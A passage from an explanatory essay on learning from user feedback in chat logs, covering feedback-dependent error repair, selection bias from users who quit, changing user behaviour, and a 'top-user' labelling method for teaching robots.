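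This probably explains part of the disagreement. It fits the 19% result best, because the judge there didn't see the user's complaint. It explains the 48% result less well, because that judge saw the complaint and still didn't prefer the answer that used it.

Qwen3-8B repaired more of the planted errors when the feedback revealed more. It repaired 49% with no feedback, 60% when a simulated user said only that something was wrong, 66% when the user identified the problem and 81% when the user explained the fix. Theory predicts this order for a verdict and a correction in words. As with "try again", though, part of the gain from "something is wrong" probably came from making the model look again.

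### What the logs leave out

A judge who sees only the request "bring me a mug" has no reason to prefer the green one. Most attempts to learn from chat logs have the same problem, because the logs record what users typed but almost never what they wanted. Researchers estimate what users wanted with a reward model, a summary written by GPT-4, or a check that the new answer does what the complaint asked. The last method is circular if the complaint was badly worded, because it judges the answer by those same words. Liang and colleagues had users mark each session as a success or failure themselves, which is better, but the users were judging an assigned task. Asking people to state their goals in advance helps only partly, since Qiu and colleagues' participants often contradicted what they had just stated.

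Chat logs also contain little information about people who give up. In an assistance game, silence can be evidence that the robot has done the right thing, but a chat user who stops typing may have got her answer or may have gone to do the job herself. Suppose 100 people receive a bad answer, 60 of them leave, and 40 write a correction, which works for 20. The log shows corrections working half the time, but only a fifth of the people got what they wanted. If the next version of the assistant is so frustrating that only the 15 most determined users correct it, and nine of them succeed, the recorded success rate rises to 60% even though fewer people got what they wanted.

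The same selection distorts how feedback appears to change over a conversation. In the LMSYS conversations that Liu, Zhang and Choi labelled, 43 of 74 second messages contained feedback, compared with 24 of 25 messages from the fifth onwards. Users may not have become more critical, because those with nothing left to correct would already have stopped. Shi, Wang and colleagues similarly acknowledge that their training data over-represents dissatisfied users because they give more feedback.

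People also change how they talk to a system as they learn what it can do. Someone who notices that an assistant ignores remarks about tone may stop making them, and a developer who counts corrections could mistake the drop for an improvement in the assistant. To guard against this, Liang and colleagues randomly assigned models to sessions without telling users which model they had. They also found little change in how well users taught over time.

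Their method for improving the model nevertheless depends on how well particular people had learned to teach it. They labelled the training sessions of the most successful quarter of users "top-user", and had the model treat every later user as one of them. Without the label, LMPC-Rollouts' success on unseen tasks fell by 10.5 points in a test on two of the robots. One top user compared teaching the robot to talking to a toddler who knows the vocabulary of a physics textbook. The model trained with the label improved results for everybody, but more for the top users (26.3 points) than for the rest (18.9 points).
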